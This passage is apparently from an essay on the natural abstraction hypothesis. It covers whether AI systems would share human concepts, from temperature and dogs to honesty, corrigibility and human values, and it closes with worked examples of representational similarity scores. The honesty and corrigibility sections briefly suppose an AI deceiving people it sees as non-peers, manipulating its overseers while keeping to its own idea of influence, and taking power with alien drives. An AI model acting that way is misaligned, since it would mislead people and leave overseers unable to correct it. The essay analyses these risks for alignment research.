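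One commenter separated the bees' concept into distance, which is a natural abstraction, and the particular distance at which they change their dance, which may be specific to bees. That threshold may be like the metre, which isn't a natural abstraction because other cultures measured in cubits and stadia. If human history ran again, people would probably choose different units and still agree that trees are taller than grass.

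More recent work builds these differences into its definitions. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) treats a concept as a large set of states of the universe. "Book", for example, covers every state in which the book exists, regardless of where Mars is. The sets a mind uses depend on what it can observe, what it can compute and, most of all, its purpose. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) also considers the actions available to an observer, because an observer that can move or handle things changes what it will observe next.

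If we add a condition for each way observers can differ, the hypothesis becomes the claim that minds form the same concepts when they have similar senses, environments, limits and goals. The 2024 post warns that this is close to the true but uninteresting claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

### The pixel game

To separate goals from everything else, the post describes a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black or white pixels. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player gets a score and the game restarts with a random pattern.

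Player A gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A could play perfectly from a table of 72 rules, one for each combination of position and colour. If A's designers penalised long programs, A would probably end up with four rules instead: in the top half, flip white pixels and leave black ones, and in the bottom half do the opposite. Both programs earn a perfect score, but only the short one uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

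Player B sees the same grid and is under the same pressure to keep its program short, but it gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square. B would probably form the concepts "rim" and "middle" and have no use for "top half". The players would then have different concepts only because their goals differ.

The example is sound, but the grid is an odd place to look for natural abstractions. Each game starts from a random pattern, so one pixel's colour gives no information about another's, and the grid has no natural latent for the players to agree on. The regions come entirely from the scoring rules. A commenter on the post made a similar point and changed the game to put both players on one grid. In that version, A has to predict which pixels B will flip, so A has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle" even though they earn A no points.

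The same thing happens to an observer with no stake in the game. A perfect grid for A and a perfect grid for B match on 18 pixels and differ on the other 18. Suppose someone finds a finished grid and knows that one of the players made it, but not which. Any one of the 18 pixels that differ identifies the player, and knowing the player settles all the others. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over those pixels for any observer.

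This applies outside the game because people have long acted on their goals. Hospitals, roads and farms are arranged around human concerns, so an AI that has to predict the human world has a reason to learn the concepts behind the arrangement, even if it doesn't share the concerns. The argument covers only concerns that have affected what the AI observes, so it gives no reason to expect an AI to learn a concept that people care about but seldom act on.

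### General competence

In the comments on the post, Wentworth accepted only some of its conditions. He agreed that the two minds must deal with mostly the same environment. He did not think they need similar senses, although he expected minds with very different senses to need more ability before they converge. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but these all became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Similarly, a capable system with a black-and-white camera could discover colour by taking pictures through coloured filters, as early colour photographers did.

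The post used a deafblind person with only a sense of smell as an extreme case. Another commenter pointed out that deafblind people in practice acquire the concepts that others have. Some learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and Helen Keller learned to speak.

Wentworth rejected the remaining conditions, that minds must have similar limits and similar goals. On his account, an environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general and capable agent must be able to use nearly all of them, learning some only when it needs them. A weaker or narrower agent uses some of them, and two weak agents with similar senses or goals will tend to use the same ones. The pixel players are extremely narrow agents, so on this view they are weak evidence of what a general agent would do.

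Wentworth says that a mind can model the world without natural abstractions. It could simulate everything at the quantum level and get correct answers, but it would need exponentially large amounts of computing power, data, or both. It could also use concepts that do not fit the world, but its predictions would then be wrong. In his view, reasoning both efficiently and correctly requires natural abstractions, so he expects nearly all highly capable systems to use them.

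*General agents contain world models* (2025) supports part of this. It proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's behaviour, and the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent improves or can achieve more complex goals. So two general agents with different preferred goals should still make similar predictions, as the theorem about natural latents requires. But the recovered model only gives the probability of each next state after each action, so the proof doesn't show which concepts each agent uses.

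Which summaries are easy to compute may also depend on the mind. A commenter on *The Plan* gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98 °C. Nobody can explain in words why it isn't −96 °C, because the answer depends on too many interacting causes for a person to track. Chemistry textbooks show the code for a simulation instead. A mind that could track thousands of causes might have useful concepts here that people could not follow. Another commenter thought that rules of thumb could help a lot with less precise questions, such as why it isn't −108 °C.

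The methanol case suggests that a powerful AI would have concepts that people lack. This is less worrying than it first appears for someone who wants to attach a goal to a human concept, because the goal depends on whether the AI also has the concepts that people use. Wentworth's argument from limited computation gives some reason to expect that it would. However, a calculation too long for a human to do without a shortcut may be trivial for a much larger mind, so that mind would have the least reason to use human concepts that save only a little work.

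### What would count against the hypothesis

The post describes conversations in which people readily agreed that many systems do not share abstractions but did not treat this as evidence against the hypothesis. This puzzled the author, who asked what would count as evidence against it.

Wentworth had already said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different limits, pressures or goals do not converge, provided that the systems were under pressure to become generally competent and had succeeded. Another commenter would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if different AI systems did not converge in how they represent reality. This commenter also expected the hypothesis to be true only under some restrictions, and thought the real question was how severe they are.

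When two systems have different concepts, a defender of the hypothesis can always use Wentworth's proviso to say that one of them isn't general enough yet. If the only accepted sign of generality is having the natural abstractions, no result could count against the hypothesis.

Researchers can test the natural abstraction hypothesis if they measure competence separately, by how well a system does on many different tasks with a fixed budget of data and computation. They would also need to identify the natural abstractions from the environment before looking inside any system, for instance by calculating each candidate's mediation and redundancy errors. It would count against the hypothesis if two systems both did well within that budget but one lacked a summary that the environment was supposed to make necessary, or if systems agreed less as they became more competent.

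Weaker systems also provide a test, because Wentworth predicts that their concepts will come from the same discrete set. Finding many agents that use endless blends of a gear's speed and temperature would be evidence against this prediction. One reader suggested that some abstractions just take less computation than others, which would make naturalness a matter of degree. Wentworth preferred to say that a system can use a natural abstraction, do the much longer calculation without it, or be wrong.

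So the reply does not make the hypothesis unfalsifiable, but the hypothesis is still far from precisely stated. The definition on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page refers to "a wide variety" of minds and "approximately the same" concepts, but does not specify how wide or how approximate. Researchers also cannot yet list the natural abstractions for everyday things in advance.

The 2024 post suggests two ways to make the hypothesis more precise. The first, proposed by agent foundations researcher Alex Altair, is to measure how much a change in goals changes a mind's concepts. The hypothesis would then say that small changes in goals have small effects on concepts, and that only an exponentially different goal would produce very different concepts. The second is to prove that an agent can't do better than chance at a goal unless the goal can be stated in terms of natural abstractions.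 Agents could still have other goals, but they couldn't pursue them successfully.

The author also describes a fallback position, in which the world might have an objective set of abstractions that many minds never use. Similarly, physicists might be right that general relativity is the correct account of gravity, even if many intelligent beings never arrive at it because they don't need it or can't do the mathematics. If abstractions are like this, designers could no longer assume that an AI would already have the concept their goal depends on.

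### One molecule in a box of gas

A box of gas is the best example of a natural abstraction, and Wentworth has discussed the observer's role most carefully in that case. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) suggested to him that pressure is a useful concept because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it.

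Soto objected that knowing the pressure of a gas tells you nothing about where a given molecule is. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that if someone observes the gas now and wants to predict where the molecule will be some time later, pressure, volume and temperature summarise everything in the observations that still helps. He said the same holds for whichever feature of the later gas the person wants to predict.

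After enough time, a gas molecule is about equally likely to be anywhere in its box, so only the box's size and shape help predict its position. Temperature becomes useful if someone wants to know the molecule's speed. A person's goal can therefore make part of this summary of the gas irrelevant, but it can't make anything outside the summary useful.

The reason is chaos. In a piece on pinball, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an initial uncertainty the size of an atom is as large as a disk after 12 bounces. At this rate, measuring the launch a million times more precisely would let an observer predict only eight or nine more bounces. Gas molecules collide billions of times a second, so even an enormous advantage in precision would extend predictions by only a tiny fraction of a second.

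Wentworth gives a second illustration in *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*. For nearly all functions that turn a million bits into a single bit, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits has less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. The 50 missing bits leave 2^50 possible inputs, about half of which give a one and half a zero.

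If a million people vote at random in a majority vote and 50 ballots go missing, those ballots could change the result only about 4% of the time. The total energy of a gas is similar, because small errors in measuring the molecules cause only small errors in the total. Wentworth suggests that concepts may generally come from the rare functions that, like these, are insensitive to missing or slightly wrong data. He does not yet have a general method for finding them.

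Chaos does not entirely remove the dependence on the observer. Wentworth told Soto that observers' senses determine which states of the gas they can tell apart, and that observers can choose only how much of this information to throw away. Soto concluded that natural abstractions do depend on the observer, because one with different senses could tell different states apart and might need a different summary. Goals might matter as well, if "natural abstraction" means the best summary for predicting some particular thing. Wentworth agreed with both points.

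Soto then asked why this did not worry Wentworth, who plans to find human concepts inside an AI. An AI might develop a goal about tiny molecular patterns during training, and its concepts might change to suit that goal before anyone looked inside. Wentworth gave the example of a game whose players learn how to win only late in the game. Until then, it makes sense for them to collect resources, gather information and build general-purpose tools. Such goals favour a general intelligence that learns many abstractions and can pick up others when it needs them.

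Wentworth thinks that humans can already understand a concept about molecular patterns if they pay attention to it. He expects a dangerous and useful AI to have a similar ability, and to already be tracking the most broadly relevant abstractions. These probably include most general properties of humans, though not the details of particular people.

By the end, the two were close to agreement. Soto described how an agent that cannot see infrared builds a thermal camera and soon thinks about heat almost as easily as if it could see it. Two agents that keep extending their senses should end up able to track nearly the same things, wherever they started. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments, because whether Wentworth's plan can work depends on how much their starting points still matter.

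The exchange left open whether "natural" can be defined without mentioning observers. A reader argued that the world itself makes concepts like pressure more natural than arbitrary ones, such as the point in America that has half the population on either side. Perhaps pressure is more natural because it helps predict and control so many other things. Soto replied that this can't be the definition, because for any summary, however arbitrary, one can construct just as many quantities that it helps predict. To call pressure more useful, one must already care about some quantities more than others. Averaging over many kinds of observer would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

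### Cutting the world into variables

Natural latents are defined over a particular set of observables, and the critics who split the hypothesis into separate claims in 2023 objected that the choice of observables can change which latents qualify. Suppose two particles on a line are always both near +1 or both near −1, with a little independent jitter. Each particle's position reveals which side of zero they are on, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could describe the same pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. The midpoint still reveals the side, but the distance reveals nothing about it, so the side is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions, and neither is obviously correct.

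Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world into parts. Causes act locally, from one patch of space and time to the next, and an animal's senses receive information about individual patches, not mixtures of distant ones. Observers can still describe each patch differently, but this does not affect natural abstractions, because relabelling a patch's contents does not change the information it carries about other patches.

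The critics were not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it is reasonable, yet it mixes information from widely separated places. They also saw no way to prevent many small, overlapping changes of description from adding up to one that mixes the whole system. A physicist working on the foundations of quantum mechanics was more sympathetic. Researchers in that field face a similar problem in choosing variables, and several of them also solve it by appealing to locality, which is one of the most basic constraints in physics.

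Locality works well for gases and gears but is harder to apply to the counting numbers, which someone who objected to the 2024 post offered as obvious proof that natural abstractions exist. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are lying on a floor, you can't tell from any one of them that there are three things. The number is redundant only across many groups of three, and an observer has to decide what to count as a group.

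Human concerns, such as the wellbeing of a city's residents, raise the same difficulty. If the observables are different days in one person's life, what they have in common is something like that person's usual mood. If the observables are different residents, it is something like the conditions of the city. Physics does not favour either choice, so an AI and its designers could each find a natural latent and still refer to different things.

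### Concepts relative to a scale

The observer also chooses how finely to look. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) describes thinking as sorting a vast number of microscopic states into far fewer groups, which are determined by the observer's resolution. The grouping also depends on the world, because a world that nobody could simplify would be random, and the shortest description of any event would be the event itself.

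In February 2026, an objection from the philosophy of physics went further. The objection is that AI systems are indeed converging, but on the world as it appears at human scale and through human instruments, not on a single structure that every mind would find.

To calculate the entropy of a gas, a physicist counts the microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the physicist first has to divide them into cells, and the entropy depends on the cell size chosen. This choice weakens Wentworth's gas example only to a limited extent, because changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of a given gas and leaves the measurable differences between states unchanged. Energy does not depend on the cells at all.

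The argument from the rest of physics is stronger. On this view, physics is a patchwork of theories that work at different scales and do not turn smoothly into one another. For example, physicists can usually treat light with a very short wavelength as rays. But where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. Explaining these lines takes methods that draw on both ray and wave theory. If theories fit together this badly, concepts learned at one scale may not translate neatly to another. An AI trained only on quantum simulations, or only on the large-scale structure of the universe, might have no concept corresponding to "chair".

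Wentworth could reply that a general agent would not study the world at only one scale. Human scientists study both quarks and galaxies, and still use the concept "chair" because it lets them predict what happens in a room with the least computation. An AI that has to deal with people would have the same reason to use it. The critic answers that combining data from every scale does not remove the observer's influence, because people chose what to record and built the instruments. This is a good reason to doubt that the agreement seen so far extends to all possible minds, but the critic gives no example of a capable mind that works at human scale without human-scale concepts.

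Designers need one AI to have the concepts their goal depends on, which is much less than agreement among all possible minds. An AI that learns from human-scale data may have those concepts either because of how the world is structured or because it learned from the same kind of data as people. If shared data explains the agreement, designers can't count on it to last once the AI gathers its own data, at scales and through instruments that people have never used.

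## Sorting human concerns by how likely an AI is to share them

An AI could share people's concepts of temperature, trees and dogs and still have no good match for honesty or wellbeing. Most of what people would want a powerful AI to protect is more like wellbeing than temperature, so it matters how far the shared concepts extend from the physical world into human life.

Researchers have rarely tried the theory on the human end of this range. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a LessWrong post by someone studying natural latents, notes that the work keeps returning to a few examples: a volume of gas, the category of dogs, and sometimes teacups, coins, trees or a simple model of a magnet. It hardly ever deals with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the argument about AI concerns values like these. The post proposes eight cases for testing the mathematics: balls, one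 particular ball named Bluey, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs, one particular dog named Fido, monogamy and consciousness. All but monogamy and consciousness correspond fairly directly to states of matter. The post predicts that eight cases will not be nearly enough, since they leave out verbs, adjectives and relations such as causation.

A fuller list might run as follows, starting with the concerns an AI is most likely to share. The order is based on argument, since no experiment has ranked human concerns this way.

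| Kind of concern | Example | Where its boundary comes from | Prospect that an AI shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities | Temperature | The world | Very good |
| Kinds of object | Ball | Mostly the world, partly the observer's senses | Good |
| Kinds of animal | Dog, human | The world, with unclear edges | Good for typical cases |
| Individuals | Fido | The world | Good once the AI has observed them |
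| Tools defined by use | Chair | Human bodies and purposes | Good if the AI has to predict people |
| Social arrangements | Marriage, monogamy | Rules that people keep, which vary | Good for any one set of rules |
| Judgements with approval built in | Honesty | Facts about conduct, plus the approval of whoever is judging | Good for the facts, doubtful for the approval |
| States of mind | Consciousness, awe | The mind that has the state, and perhaps the mind judging it | Uncertain |
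| Human values as a whole | What people would want after careful thought | Human minds, and a choice about how to interpret them | Disputed |

### Quantities, objects and animals

Temperature is the concept an AI is most likely to share, because chaos wipes out almost all other information about a gas for any observer. Even Yudkowsky expects some agreement on concepts like this. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, someone who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalled that Yudkowsky used to be the more optimistic of the two of them about whether an AI could keep a concept as its ontology changed. Yudkowsky's example was the carbon atoms in a diamond, a concept he thought was stable enough that AI developers would solve the problem along the way. Another commenter wondered whether the difficulty varied by concept, with diamond among the easy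 ones and kindness to humans much harder.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), a follow-up by the test suite's author, argues that the concept of a ball is a latent variable, something a mind has to infer. Nobody can see or hold "balls in general". The concept is a collection of approximate facts: balls are roughly round, fly as a unit when thrown, and squash a little and then bounce. Even Bluey is something that a mind pieces together from patches of colour and pressure on the hand. Toddlers do this easily, which suggests that the world's structure makes the grouping easy to find, at least for human brains.

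A mind's senses and habits still affect which similarities it uses to group things. One reader of the test suite mentioned studies in which people sorted objects mainly by shape, while dogs relied more on size and texture. An orange is a fruit, but it is also round and throwable, so the world alone may not determine whether a mind should group it with balls or with fruit.

In some ways an AI is more likely to share the concept "dog" than "ball", because many separate features of dogs identify the same kind of animal. Adragna's worry about grey three-legged dogs concerns which extra concepts an AI would have, and gives little reason to think that it would lack "dog".

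"Human" matters far more, and opinions differ on how natural a concept it is. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argued that it is natural in the same way as "tree", because it summarises everything about one human that is relevant to humans far away. A commenter on his later post disagreed, arguing that carbon atoms arranged as diamond have a clear natural abstraction, but that people already mean different things by "human" and will disagree more once someone can make variations on humans. The commenter suggested that "thinking being", as a matter of degree, might be more natural.

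Another commenter was less troubled by an AI with a strange concept of humans. A person's mind running on a computer would be physically very unlike a biological human but might be human in every way that matters, and the same could be true of whatever fits the AI's concept. This is possible, but it relies on luck. A cluster can have a definite centre and an unclear edge, so two minds that agree about the centre may disagree about which cases at the edge belong. Nearly all humans alive today are near the centre, but an AI free to create new beings could create ones at the edge.

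Individuals such as the dog Fido have fairly clear boundaries, because Fido keeps the same combination of markings, habits and DNA from day to day, and no other dog shares it. But an AI needs to have encountered Fido, or at least records of him, to have a concept of him.

Language models learn mostly from text people wrote, so their environment differs greatly from ours. This could partly reverse the order of the list for them. Human writing is full of marriages, promises and lies, while temperature appears mainly as something people report.

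### Chairs and marriages

Stools, recliners, rocking chairs and airplane seats are all chairs but have little in common physically. A reader who suggested adding "chair" to the test suite worried that it was not a natural abstraction, because chairs share only their suitability for seating one person. That suitability depends on the length of human legs and the way human knees bend. A wheeled robot that sorted the contents of a room by what it could do with them might group chairs with low tables as obstacles.

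The middle part of Yudkowsky's position concerns affordances, the actions that a thing makes possible for a particular agent. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones less well the more they are about affordances. Another commenter noted that an advanced AI will have very different sensors and means of acting from a person's, so its affordances will differ too.

Chairs seem a mild case, because human bodies are part of the world. An AI that has to predict where people will go when they enter a room has a good reason to represent what they can sit on, even if it never sits.

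Marriage depends on rules rather than bodies. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's comment, someone asked for examples of concepts that do not depend on the mind using them, and one person answered "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Another commenter objected to "marriage" because, after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while the commenter would say that they had. Some people would also deny that two men can be married to each other.

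Whether a couple is married under French law, or under the rules of the Catholic Church, is a fact that any sufficiently informed mind could look up. People differ over which rules they treat as deciding the matter. An AI could therefore learn both concepts of marriage accurately and still not know which one a person meant when asking it to protect marriage. Monogamy is similarly ambiguous, since a couple may be monogamous by their promises but not by their behaviour, or the reverse. In both cases, designers could resolve much of the ambiguity by saying which rules or facts they mean.

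### Is an ambush dishonest?

Honesty is harder to pin down. It matters directly to AI safety because designers don't want AI systems to deceive them. A reader who proposed it for the test suite doubted whether the concept would make sense to a goal-directed superintelligence.

The reader gave the example of an ant trap. The ants take the bait for food and carry poison home to their nest, so whoever set the trap has deceived them. Yet we would hardly call this person dishonest. The reader thought this was because honesty applies to communication between agents, and people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. But a superintelligent AI might see people the same way. The reader feared that if honesty makes sense only between agents of roughly equal standing who deal with each other, trying to make such an AI honest would be useless.

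Another reader raised the example of war. An ambush is deceptive, and so is leaking false information to a spy to lure the enemy into a trap, but neither seems to belong in the same category as ordinary lying. Waving a white flag and then attacking whoever approaches, however, is dishonest and quite bad, because it damages a means of communication that both armies want to keep so that surrender remains possible.

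These cases separate two definitions that normally go together:

| Case | Does someone deliberately cause a false belief? | Does someone abuse a signal that both sides want to be able to trust? | Would people usually call it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant trap | Yes, if ants have beliefs | No | No |
| Ambush | Yes | No | Rarely |
| False information leaked to a spy | Yes | No | Rarely |
| False white flag | Yes | Yes | Yes |

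The definition based on shared signals fits ordinary usage better in all four cases. It is also the one that gives the first reader reason to worry. Armies respect the white flag partly because each may need it one day. An AI that never expected to need people's trust could understand this arrangement perfectly and still see no reason to apply it to its own dealings with people.

A third reader thought the shared signal was only part of the explanation. This reader argued that "honesty" belongs with words such as "pest", "roadblock", "contamination" and "flourishing", whose definitions contain a judgement that the thing is good or bad. Ambushes are sometimes justified, and for that reason alone people hesitate to call them dishonest, even if they match dishonesty in every other respect. The reader joked that people describe themselves as strategically deceptive and others as dishonest. If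 so, the boundary depends on the speaker's loyalties, and an AI could learn where each person would draw it but could not learn a single correct one from the world.

Designers might avoid some of this problem by aiming at the cruder concept. A rule against deliberately causing false beliefs in people is stricter than human honesty, since it would forbid ambushes and surprise parties. The AI would need a concept of what people believe, but the rule does not depend on anyone's approval or on whether the AI regards people as its equals. Flourishing, which is close to what the city in the earlier example wants for its residents, has no obvious substitute of this kind. Without the element of approval, "flourishing" would be a list of facts about health, income and friendships, with no basis for deciding which of them make a life go well.

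### Yudkowsky on reflective concepts

In his comment, Yudkowsky gave "easy to understand" as an example of a reflective concept, one whose boundary depends on the mind that uses it. Whether a proof is easy depends on how much effort it takes the reader, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Yudkowsky therefore expected a larger difference than a slightly shifted boundary. An AI might have no such concept at all, and instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, or by whether it can predict them. He allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough for an AI to have some matching concept.

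He thought most people cannot tell when a definition contains a step that depends on their own minds, because they mistake a boundary drawn by their minds for one in the world. He considered corrigibility and human values heavily reflective in this sense, and suggested that anyone who can notice such steps try writing out definitions of both concepts.

An AI might understand corrigibility differently from humans. A corrigible AI must not talk its overseers out of correcting it, but it must give them information, and any information may change their minds. Whether a message informs or manipulates them depends on a judgement about proper influence, so an AI with a different idea of influence could break the rule against manipulation while following its own version of it.

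Another commenter pointed out that much of what people ultimately want concerns their own experience, such as being happy, delighted or free of pain, and that people also want some control over their own futures. The commenter contrasted this with a robot that wants only to minimise the amount of blue stuff in the universe, a goal that concerns the robot itself only if it is blue.

Yudkowsky's 2024 comment is milder than his position in 2022, when he called an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". A reader who compared the two statements wasn't sure whether he had changed his mind or was just being more careful in conversation. The 2022 statement suggests that an AI might share almost nothing on the graded list, while the 2024 comment places the trouble mainly at chairs and below.

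Someone else asked whether the argument proved too much, since two people also have different brains and so may mean different things by "be helpful". Others answered that humans share roughly the same brain design, so reflective concepts differ between people only in degree. By contrast, a person might think about a task in terms of willpower where an AI would think in terms of electrical power or computing threads. The questioner then asked how much difference is too much, and nobody gave a figure.

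An AI without human-like values could in principle still be safe if it reliably turned down chances to take power from people. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay by a writer who was about to join Anthropic, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work. But it calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives extremely dangerous, and says that if people had to try it with early systems, they should aim to move quickly to another arrangement.

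### Modelling people without resembling them

A concept called "reflective" may depend on the mind of whoever is using it or on someone else's mind. Whether a joke is funny to *me* depends on my mind, but to an AI my mind is part of the environment, like the weather. Several replies to Yudkowsky relied on this distinction. One commenter said that if they met an intelligent alien species, they could in principle learn to predict what it finds easy to understand, what it values and what it considers ethical, without using the mental machinery they use to think about themselves.

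A longer reply argued that an AI would need to model human values. Those values depend on what goes on inside humans, but so do human behaviour and everything it affects. Predicting people from their goals takes much less computation than tracking their neurons, so an efficient predictor of the human world should represent human values somewhere in its model, as fairly explicit variables. With less confidence, the commenter expected the model to also represent what people's values would become if they thought about them for longer. As an example, the commenter had found it useful to anticipate what a young cousin would come to care about while growing up.

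Another participant objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. The reply was that a predictor would do better by tracking both, because people use their stated values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. It would also help to know what people are failing to express, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make.

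This argument is persuasive for values that often affect behaviour, and the list supports it, since marriage and honesty both affect much of what people do and write. But the commenter who made the argument added that an AI's own values would not, by default, be related in any particular way to its model of human values.

Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later. He thought it obvious that an AI would not use "easy to understand" the way a human does. He at first wondered why Yudkowsky considered this relevant, then guessed that Yudkowsky was used to correcting newcomers who imagine AIs as people. Wentworth thought "easy *for a human* to understand" might well be a natural concept in our environment for any mind that has to predict humans, though he was not confident of this. If so, the AI would have the human version of the concept but use it very differently,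 so people could not rely on their intuitions about what a mind with that concept would do.

Suppose an AI is planning a project with a human team. It may correctly predict that one part of the design is too hard for the team to follow, and use this to forecast delays. A human engineer with the same concept of difficulty would also feel the difficulty, and might simplify the design for their own sake. The AI uses the concept to predict other minds, and the concept has no such effect on its own work. It also wouldn't make the AI explain its plans more simply, unless the AI had some reason to want people to understand them.

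This difference could matter most for states of mind. One commenter, describing a view they thought Yudkowsky mostly shared, said that awe and laughter are complicated products of evolution, and that only a small fraction of possible minds may have any emotions at all. People model one another partly by using their own emotional machinery, which an AI would lack. It might eventually form an abstraction for awe without understanding how awe feels. Another commenter compared an AI's use of kindness to an actor playing a serial killer, who can be convincing without feeling the urge to kill.

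How serious this is depends on what designers need. To avoid causing people pain, an AI has to recognise their pain reliably, and a good outside model might be enough for that, just as a doctor can treat a kind of pain they have never had. The outside model is weakest for unfamiliar minds. Nobody has a record of reliable answers from which an AI could learn whether a new kind of being is conscious, and human intuitions, which rest on resemblance to ourselves, may be wrong.

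Another contributor to the thread distinguished between an AI being able to predict how something will score by human standards and having "choose what scores highly by human standards" as part of its goal. This person expected most powerful AIs to be able to make the prediction, but thought that giving one the goal would require the natural abstraction hypothesis to be true. An adult can understand how a four-year-old divides people into Good and Evil and still think the division has little to do with how governments work. A powerful AI might regard human concepts in the same way.

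Prediction alone can also leave a concept undefined where people most need it. Wentworth, arguing a side he does not hold, described an AI that models everything as quantum fields and is asked to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. While people are present, the AI can predict whether they will make sounds of approval. A commenter pointed out that when nobody is there to ask, the AI's answer to "Would a human accept this?" depends on whatever internal criteria happened to match human reactions during training, and these may no longer resemble human judgement. An AI with a compact concept of what a person believes and wants could apply it to cases that no person ever sees.

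Critics in the thread found the quantum example unconvincing. One argued that a model that can simulate a philosopher well enough to predict their next word would have had to learn to read opinions from the simulation, and would have practised this constantly in training. The objection has some force if the AI is otherwise accurate about people, but it doesn't show that the AI could still read opinions correctly when there was no real philosopher to check them against.

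### Human values as a whole

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth compared human values to the branching patterns of trees, which are part of the information in the concept "tree". Similarly, he expected "human" to be a natural abstraction and human values to be one part of the information it contains. Values are a jumble of habits that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but he did not see this as an obstacle, because trees are also an evolutionary jumble and neural networks still learn "tree" easily.

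He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would develop a simple internal representation of human values. He was most unsure how to think about properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves.

In a later comment on someone else's summary, Wentworth said that the 70% covered the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure whether human values themselves are natural. The 2020 post refers to values themselves, so the comment either corrects its wording or narrows its claim.

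Wentworth said his doubts came mainly from differences between cultures. The mathematics of natural latents helps show why these differences matter. Wentworth and Lorell describe an art project in which Alice draws green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy with only the green ones, to which he adds his own purple lines. Someone using Alice's picture to predict Bob's needs to remember only the green lines. If people's values are like these pictures, the natural latent over people contains only what everyone shares. In a small community, that could be a great deal. Across all of humanity, it might be little more than an aversion to pain, attachment to one's children and some need for company, which leaves out most of what people argue about.

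Sharing the inputs may still matter a lot. People disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to give up for other things, but they need roughly the same idea of liberty to have that argument. In another discussion of the hypothesis, one participant thought it probably holds for everything except morality, because there are infinitely many valid moralities. Another answered that natural abstractions might provide the menu of possible norms, and that choosing among them is a separate question. An AI that knew only the possible norms could understand every side of a moral dispute, but its designers would have to choose among the norms or give it a way to choose.

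It is also unclear to what extent a person has a single set of values for an AI to represent. A participant in the thread on Wentworth's post compared people, as a superintelligence might see them, to a thermostat. A thermostat's behaviour is consistent with wanting the room at 20 °C, or only its own sensor, or the whole world. People are more complicated but raise the same problem. Driving for convenience is a mistake if someone's real goal is to survive, but it may be sensible if their goal is broader. On this view, finding human values in human behaviour requires interpretation, and an AI cannot work out which interpretation to use through intelligence alone.

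A critic replied that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. The critic added that evolution and the workings of the brain, as well as behaviour, are evidence of what people want. The first participant accepted this only in part, arguing that knowing humans evolved helps only someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, which requires having already interpreted some of them.

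## Measuring whether trained models converge on the same concepts

So far, the case that minds will share concepts has rested mostly on argument. Trained neural networks provide direct evidence, because researchers can give two networks built by different teams the same inputs and compare what happens inside them.

A network encodes each input as a long list of numbers. Researchers compare two networks by how each arranges a set of items, meaning which items have similar encodings and how similar they are. A representational similarity score measures how alike the two arrangements are. Comparing the lists number by number would be pointless, since they may differ in length and the seventh number in one has no special connection to the seventh in the other.

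### Scoring five items

Suppose three networks encode each of five items as a single number, which is a position on a line:

| Item | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | −10 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Bus | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in network A but the cat in network B. The wolf and the cat also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks, while the car and the bus are nearest to each other in both. Two of the five items match, so the score is 0.4. Counting each item's two nearest neighbours raises the score to 0.8, because in both networks each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals.

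Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. It first shifts each network's positions so that they average zero, which for A gives −5.2, −4.2, −2.2, 4.8 and 6.8. It then multiplies the positions of every pair of items, so dog and wolf get 21.8 and dog and bus get −35.4. The result is a table of 25 numbers, called a kernel, which is positive wherever two items lie on the same side of the average. Finally, CKA multiplies the two networks' tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the size of each table (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that identical patterns score 1. A and B score 0.93, even though they disagree about which animals are closest, because both have animals at one end and vehicles at the other, and that contrast contributes most of the sum.

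Network C shows the opposite. Every item has the same nearest neighbour as in A, so the overlap is 1, but the cat is far from everything else and the CKA score is only 0.23.

Real encodings have hundreds or thousands of numbers per item, and researchers usually judge closeness by the angle between two lists. The two measures can still disagree this much, so whether networks appear to be converging may depend on which measure a researcher picks.

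### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

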